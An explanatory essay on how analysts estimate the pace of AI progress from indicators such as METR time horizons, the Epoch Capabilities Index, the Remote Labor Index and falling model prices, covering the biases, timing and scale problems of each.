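# Estimating AI progress from indirect indicators that disagree

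## Choosing what to estimate

Nobody can directly measure how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving, so analysts infer the pace from indirect evidence such as test scores, the prices companies charge for using their models, spending on data centres, job advertisements, patents and revenue. In late 2026 these indicators disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Capital spending on AI is also climbing steeply, but productivity statistics and employment have moved little.

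Whether these facts conflict depends on what one is trying to estimate. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it properly, even if no one uses it that way yet. An indicator (some writers say proxy) is a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence of capability or of its growth. Most indicators measure something other than capability itself, and some are more closely related to it than others.

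### The chain from spending to jobs

AI companies buy or rent computing power, mostly chips in data centres, and pay researchers to find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. They use both to train a model, measure its scores on tests, and offer it to customers at some price. Customers then use it and pay for it. Employment and output per hour can change only after that, once enough businesses have rearranged enough of their work.

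| Link in the chain | Indicators | Kind | What the indicator leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and staff | Capital spending; job postings by AI companies | Input | Whether the money and people produce better models |
| Computing power and algorithms | Computation used in training; patents and papers | Input | How good the unpublished ideas are |
| Models, their test scores and prices | Benchmark scores and indices built from them; time horizon; price at fixed performance | Output | Whether skill on the test carries over to other work |
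| Use and revenue | Sales, user numbers, reported speed-ups | Effect | What customers would have managed without AI |
| Jobs and productivity | Employment; postings in occupations that AI could take over; output per hour | Effect | How much of any change AI caused |

Price at fixed performance is the lowest price, on a given date, of using a model that reaches a given test score. Job postings appear twice in the table because an AI company's postings for researchers reflect an input to AI progress, while a drop in a bank's postings for clerks may be an effect of it.

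The chain also loops, because revenue pays for the next data centre and developers now use models to help write the code and run the experiments behind the next models. Analysts measure this help as uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. A rise in spending can therefore be a cause of progress, a result of earlier progress, or a bet on future progress.

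### Timing and error

A leading indicator moves before capability does. If a company orders a data centre in 2026 that opens in 2028, the orders show up in spending figures about two years before anyone can train a model there. An analyst who treats 2026 spending as a sign of 2026 capability is about two years early.

An indicator lags when it moves only after the thing it is meant to track. Electricity is the usual example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites research showing that sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch,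 and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. But even a lag of a few years would make flat productivity in 2026 weak evidence about what models can do that year.

Noise is random error, which averages out over many readings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best earlier model had a time horizon of about five hours, so the new reading was compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed rather than timed how long humans would need for many of them. A noisy reading like this one is much more informative when compared with the readings for earlier and later models.

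Bias is systematic error in one direction, and more readings do not remove it. Time horizons depend on estimates of how long each task takes a human. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those estimates, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A true horizon of 10 hours could then come out as 23 hours or as a little over 4. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A constant factor multiplies the early and late readings alike, so it cancels in their ratio. An indicator can therefore be badly wrong about the level of capability and still accurate about its growth. The bias does not cancel if it changes along the scale, for instance if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler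 lacked the data to check that.

A shared error is one that affects several indicators. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, presents three measures that show progress speeding up. All three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes both fields easy targets for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. If work that is harder to check has improved more slowly, all three measures overstate general progress. Because they could share this error, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three measures from unrelated sources.

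### Four quantities that go by the name of progress

Two indicators can disagree without any of these faults, because they may measure different things. At least four quantities are regularly called AI progress.

Most tests come closest to measuring capability on well-specified tasks, but an analyst estimating it still has to choose the tasks and the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps are tenfold. A constant doubling time therefore need not mean a constant rate of progress. Skill on checkable tasks also doesn't guarantee skill on other tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also fell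 short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review). More generally, Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than humans in 80% of domains might be close to general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

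The price of a given capability can fall while the best models get no better, as when a developer matches last year's top score at a tenth of the price. A new model can also set a record while costing more to run than any earlier model. Price matters more than records for estimating how soon AI will be common in call centres.

The speed of AI research is a third possibility, and much of the recent argument is about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually deep access to one company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's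 own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain. The answer depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate from public models alone, but that including unreleased models rules this out.

The pace of progress is also distinct from the uplift of the people doing the research. If coding and waiting for experiments each take half of a research project's time, AI that doubles coding speed cuts the project to three quarters of its former length. The project then runs 1.33 times as fast, although the programmers correctly report coding twice as fast. Sarma and colleagues add that if each new advance is harder to find than the last, rising automation may be only enough to keep progress at its current pace.

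Economic effect comes last, and a made-up example shows how little of a capability gain may reach it. In year one, AI can do tasks that take up 20% of all working hours. Businesses use it for 2% of hours, and it halves the time that work takes, which saves 1% of all labour time. In year two, AI can do tasks that take up 40% of hours, but businesses use it for only 2.5%, so the saving is 1.25%. Capability by this measure has doubled in a year, while productivity has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is hard to detect among the other things that affect output per hour. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so their average would not estimate either.

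Forecasts for a single year can also be accurate about one quantity and wrong about another. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, checked a set of predictions about 2025 and found that they were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth.

### How far the definition moves a date

The RAND review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project computing power, and extensions of past trends. It defines AGI roughly as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues divide what is being forecast into three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then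 it enters widely used products; then its effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, because they are forecasting different stages.

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all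 occupations.

Respondents to both questions were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between the two dates should not be read as the time society needs to put the technology to use, although the RAND review describes the later date as one that requires deployment as well as capability. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues suspect that the gap is largely a framing effect, but they also consider that people may have read adoption into the second question despite the instruction, or thought of physical work only when the word was "occupation". Answers also depended on the format of the question. On the all-tasks question, people who named a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a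 fixed year put it 34 years away.

The dates are old. Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, though that is a narrower target put to a different group of people. The size of the gap between the dates is still informative. Some of it comes from real differences between targets, and some from how people interpret the question. An analyst can avoid much of the confusion over interpretation by writing down, before looking at any data, an observation that would settle whether the target has been met.

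### What RAND's ratings cover

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals. They give a high rating to the growth of training computation (roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010), capital investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's performance improves with more computation and data, get a medium rating because nobody knows whether they will hold at larger scales or under new training methods. Predictions of particular dates and forecasts of economic impact get a low rating. The ratings are based on how consistent and independent each signal is, so a high rating does not mean that a signal predicts timing well.

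On that reading, the high rating for capital investment is hard to reconcile with the review's own discussion of it. The companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other. A company may also spend because it fears that a rival will get there first. I would therefore not treat the spending as independent evidence for the forecasts. It is strong evidence that far more computing power is coming, after adjusting for the part of the increase that only reflects higher equipment prices. Agreement among forecasts should also count for less, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and the review warns that their errors may be correlated.

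Sarma and colleagues argue for using several imperfect signals together because each is weak alone. AI systems can reach near-ceiling scores within months on tests meant to last for years, and test questions leak into training data. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. Independent trends can still corroborate each other when they converge, and a divergence is a reason to re-examine them. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour frequent readings of many kinds, including time horizons, privately held tests and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, over a search for one definitive measure. Their argument holds only as far as the signals are independent, and only if they are evidence about the same thing.

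### The order of work

1. Name the quantity to estimate, its unit, the period, and whether unreleased models count.
2. Place each available indicator on the chain and write down whether it should lead or lag the target, and by how long.
3. Correct each indicator for its known biases, and put a range on its noise.
4. Where the corrected indicators still disagree, find out whether they differ in target, in timing or in error.
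5. Combine those that bear on the target, giving less weight to indicators that share a source of error.
6. Turn the result into a probability distribution over dates for a stated milestone.

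## Reading benchmark trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of capability available, but a single benchmark can't show a long trend. A model that scores 0% may be close to getting its first right answer or far from it, and two models that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder work. New models often move from one extreme to the other within months. Measuring a longer trend requires many tests of different difficulty, placed on one scale.

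### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which resembles the one examiners use to compare people who sat different papers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. It is higher for a test whose questions are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

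Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model's capability and a test's difficulty as C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the score and α is the test's slope. In a made-up example, model X took only test A, which has a slope of 4, and scored 60%. Model Y took only test B, which has a slope of 5, and scored 40%. X is therefore ln(0.6/0.4)/4 = 0.10 units above the difficulty of A, and Y is 0.08 units below the difficulty of B. To compare X with Y, the analyst needs to know how far apart the two difficulties are, and can estimate this from a third model that took both tests. Model Z scored 69% on A, which puts it 0.20 units above A, and 12% on B, which puts it 0.40 units below B. B is then 0.60 units harder than A, and Y is 0.60 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.42 units more capable than X.

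Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values whose predicted scores are closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so there are many models that serve as Z. Since only differences affect the scores, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. They set WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, at zero. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

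On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so Y's lead over X in the example equals about nine months of progress. A single number leaves out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

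### Time horizons

METR took its unit from human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a long critique of AI measurement, writes the curve as

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

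where t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the ECI formula again, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the capability. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. It succeeds on half of the 4-hour tasks, 80% of the 1-hour tasks and 20% of the 16-hour tasks.

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, an example from the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The estimate depends on how METR measures human times. METR averages the times of successful attempts at each task and ignores the failures. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

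Ho and colleagues checked whether ECI and time horizons agree. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. By their conversion, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months.

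### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The slope of a trend gives the pace of progress, and a change in the slope suggests that the pace has changed. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for such a change in four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each metric it compared eight curves for the score y at time t.

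| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line with at most one bend | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
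| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that goes to infinity at date t₀ |

In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Time horizons are measured on a logarithmic scale, so a straight trend line already means exponential growth in hours.

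A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by expanding-window validation. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how far its predictions missed the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each window. They then dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% of the days, to see whether the winner changed. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns also counted as a best performer.

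The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, in case the result depended on which models counted:

- only the models that set a record on release
- all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record
- daily values on a straight line drawn from each record to the next

The conclusions held for all four measures. ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all sped up compared with a single straight line through the data from 2023 onward. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

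Epoch AI offers two explanations for why WeirdML, unlike the other three metrics, showed no speedup. One is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. The other is that the analysis missed a real speedup, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The analysis also can't identify what made the other three metrics speed up, because the label "reasoning model" covers three changes that developers made within a few months. They began to spend more computation on each answer, to use more reinforcement learning and to train models to write out their reasoning.

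Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because the reasoning split continues at a steady pace while the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date.

The speed-up might also have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier revision of METR's tasks, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending and could no longer grow as fast. METR's figures for November 2026 don't show this slowdown yet.

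### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues report for METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach horizons as long as 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. METR had to write longer tasks to measure horizons this long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less.

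Analysts should be careful about combining numbers from the old and new task sets. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at its release in November 2025. Tenfold growth would bring the best public model to about 48 hours a year later, far above 27 hours. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed, since a new task set can shift every model's measured horizon up or down. The doubling time is safer to use if it comes from models measured on the same tasks.

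Cotra's forecast shows how much a single reading can mislead. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November measurement of 27 hours is close to the original median, although METR used harder tasks for it.

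Progress is less clear on tasks where success depends on judgement. A developer cannot easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. Models have improved at designing evaluations, although METR's staff found none of their designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

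### A test built from paid work

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index is intended to measure economically valuable remote work, because tests of isolated skills give little insight into automation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

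When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These numbers are strong evidence against the view that AI improves only on tasks that a computer can grade. However, some of the gain comes from the stronger scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety gave its newer models, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job. The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does, such as finding and keeping clients, and a score of 41.3% does not mean that clients have handed over 41.3% of their projects to AI.

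### Faults and how they show

**Saturation.** A benchmark stops being informative before its scores stop rising. On a test with a slope of 4, a rise from 50% to 55% represents 0.05 units of capability, while a rise from 94% to 99% represents 0.46, or about ten months of progress at 0.55 units a year. When scores are near the top, a few errors in the answer key can therefore move an estimate by months. The usual warning sign is a confidence interval that widens from one model to the next, as METR's did before it replaced its tasks. Estimates are also unreliable at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models do well on them yet.

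**Leaked questions.** Published questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, did so for GDPval, a public test of professional work. Five models scored 13 to 28 points lower on the extended version. Harder questions could explain the drop, but they would not by themselves explain the change in order. Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public test (78.6%) and highest on the extended one (65.3%), while Grok 4.6 fell from first (86.0%) to third. These results are consistent with leakage, but also with a new set of questions that happens to suit Fable 5.

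**Tuning to tests.** Developers can also train for a known test without seeing its questions. A model tuned this way beats the index's prediction on one popular benchmark and falls short elsewhere, but so does a model that is truly better at that kind of task, until somebody tries both on fresh tasks of the same kind. Tuning also distorts the index for other models. Suppose the developer of Z in the earlier example had trained it for test B, raising its score there from 12% to 27%. B would then seem only 0.40 units harder than A, and Y's lead over X would fall from 0.42 to 0.22 units, although neither X nor Y had changed. Using many models in place of Z reduces this error, unless most of their developers tune to the same tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far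 those models trail closed ones.

**Selection of checkable tasks.** Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, because these are cheap to run. A large gap between test results and results at work is a sign of this selection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two using OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the time horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

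Part of that gap may come from tasks that no model could have finished, for example because a file was missing. Naam also takes up this objection. If 15% of real requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. With a slope of 1, that alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. This is much less than a factor of 33, so a large gap between clean and messy work would remain.

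**Release cadence.** A developer that ships four small updates instead of one large one puts four points on the chart. If every release has equal weight in the fit, periods with many releases have more influence on the curve, and a rush of small records can look like a burst of progress. Lewis imagines a company that holds back its best model, then releases it either in one step or in a hundred. The final capability is the same, but a count of records would show a surge with a hundred steps and a slowdown with one. Analysts can check for this distortion by replacing releases with daily values and seeing whether the trend changes, which Epoch AI's did not.

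A developer can let a model reason for longer, or run it several times and keep the best answer, so some of any gain in scores comes from spending more on each attempt. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens (word fragments), at 2.22, almost level with the newer Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 with 16,000, which suggests how unequal budgets can blur a comparison. To make a fair comparison, an analyst has to hold the budget fixed or report the cost next to the score.

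### Whether capability has a unit

Even a test without any of these faults might not show whether progress is accelerating. That requires comparing the size of a recent gain with an earlier one, so a step on the scale must mean the same amount everywhere. Degrees Celsius have this property, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Epoch AI claims that ECI has it too, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

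The Remote Labor Index figures above show the difficulty. They cover about eight months from October 2025 to June 2026 and five more to November. The same three scores give three different answers about whether progress sped up:

| Way of measuring the gain | First 8 months | Next 5 months | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points per month | 1.7 | 5.1 | Three times as fast |
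| Growth of the score per month | 26% | 21% | Somewhat slower |
| Change in ln(s/(1 − s)) per month | 0.25 | 0.26 | Steady |

The last row uses the logistic scale that ECI is based on. The modeller chooses this scale rather than deriving it from the data, and another S-shaped curve may fit the scores equally well while spacing the models differently. Lewis thinks this choice alone makes only a minor difference to the overall picture.

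Time horizons have the same problem, even though they are measured in hours. Lewis points out that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours. On METR's tasks, each additional 6 percentage points of raw score roughly doubles the horizon. On that view, the nearly straight ECI line and the steep time-horizon curve show the same progress on different vertical scales.

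Lewis then asks whether the speed-up that both indices show in 2024 came from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate strong from weak models more sharply. METR's suite has a similar change in task type, from single software actions among its shortest tasks to whole jobs among its longer ones. Small differences between models grow over a job with many steps. If a job has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of such jobs, and a model at 95% finishes 60%. METR's trend bends upwards at a raw score of about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. The trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentler slope, doesn't bend.

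ECI fits a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for tests whose scores rise more steeply with ability. The correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and Lewis doubts that. If Lewis is right, ECI and time horizons share an error, and their agreement about 2024 adds little evidence. The same doubt applies to METR's estimate of faster progress on Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

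Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but an analyst can test it further. A distortion of the scale should bend a trend at a particular score, while a real acceleration should bend it at a particular date. Developers reach the same score at different times, so an analyst can plot each developer separately and check whether the bends share a score or a date. This would not catch tests that favour reasoning models as such, which would require a trend on older tests where scores can still rise.

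Fithian's work on METR's data also supports the reply. Human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI on tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty is roughly linear in the logarithm of human time. A burst of growth while models crossed that range could be an artefact. The best horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025, so this irregularity cannot explain the growth since then, although METR's longest new tasks may have irregularities of their own.

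For many purposes, the analyst does not need a natural unit. The order of the models and the date when one first passes a given score stay the same however the scale is stretched. Extrapolation does depend on the scale, but only a little over short distances. If the latest pace on the Remote Labor Index continues, the three ways of measuring that pace put a score of 50% one to two months after November 2026 and a score of 90% four to ten months after.

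## Reading the prices of AI models

Prices show what a model's answers cost, which benchmark scores leave out. But people use "the price of AI" to mean at least four quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

### Four prices

The list price is what a company charges per million tokens. Most companies set one price for input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model writes. Price at fixed performance is the lowest cost of reaching a given test score. The price of the best model is the cost of running the same test on the model with the highest score. The cost of a finished task is the average amount a customer pays per success, including failed attempts.

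Suppose a company's flagship model costs $10 per million output tokens and, to keep the arithmetic simple, input is free. A year later the company releases a new flagship, a reasoning model, for $5 per million output tokens, and a small model for $1.

| | Old flagship | New flagship | New small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| Tokens written per question | 2,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
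| Score | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per question | $0.02 | $0.20 | $0.004 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.04 | $0.25 | $0.008 |
| Cost per correct answer if a person checks each one for $2 | $4.04 | $2.75 | $4.01 |

The flagship's list price per token halves. The price of reaching a 50% score falls fivefold, because the small model can now reach it. But the flagship writes 20 times as many tokens per question, so each question costs ten times as much as before, and each correct answer costs about six times as much.

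The order changes again in the last row, where a person has to check every answer. That makes failed attempts expensive, so the new flagship is the cheapest of the three. A customer may therefore have good reason to pay 50 times as much per question for a better model.

### The price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025, revised March 2026) gives the most careful estimate of price at fixed performance. It uses token prices from April 2024 to October 2025, recovered from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. Each model's score and the number of tokens it used come from Epoch AI's evaluations. Multiplying the number of tokens by the lowest available price gives the cost of running the whole benchmark.

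They did this for GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and the coding test SWE-bench Verified. A model adds a new observation whenever its price changes, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they then fitted

log P = β₀ + β₁ · logit(S) + β₂ · t + ε

where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the model's score, t is time in years and ε is the error. The logit, ln(S/(1 − S)), is the same scale that ECI uses. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price for models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

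The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The table gives the yearly fall in price as a factor, with 90% intervals.

| Models in the regression | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few |
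| The same, after hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | too few |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | too few |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first row as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1, so those data are compatible with no fall.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues divide the yearly price improvement for open-weight models by the yearly gain from cheaper hardware, which leaves about 3 times a year. Their divisor of 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year. But "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", the Epoch AI estimate they cite, implies a divisor of 1.3, which would leave about 3.5. The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the price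 of a GPQA-Diamond score hardly fell, and after the hardware adjustment it rose. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test.

The rate at which prices fall also varies widely by score. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score and fitted each group separately, the price fell by a factor of about 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. They think newer methods, such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), may explain the faster decline at the top. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score is rarely efficient, which leaves more room to cut prices. The figure of 31 warrants caution, though, because a similar analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues for an earlier forum post had only two data points above a score of 70%.

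### Why other estimates differ so much

Before this work, the best-known estimate came from Epoch AI, which found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. For each record score on six benchmarks, its researchers tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match it between April 2023 and March 2025. They fitted a separate line to the prices for each score.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They priced whole benchmarks instead of tokens, their data start later, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

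The switch from tokens to benchmarks matters most for reasoning models, which may be cheap per token but expensive per question, so Epoch AI had left them out. Among the models it kept, the cost of running a benchmark fell at a similar rate to the price per token. The largest gap in six trends was between a fall of 200 times a year and one of 400. The later start date explains the difference between the estimates less well. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their data miss the first, possibly unusual, stage of the market, but when Epoch AI dropped its own data from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year.

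The small number of models probably explains much more. Epoch AI used 36 distinct prices in its whole analysis and accepted trends with as few as four. The trend for models that match GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond has four prices, from GPT-4o itself at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to the small model Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. The fitted line falls 53-fold in seven months. Extrapolating that to a full year gives roughly 900-fold, the top of the widely cited range.

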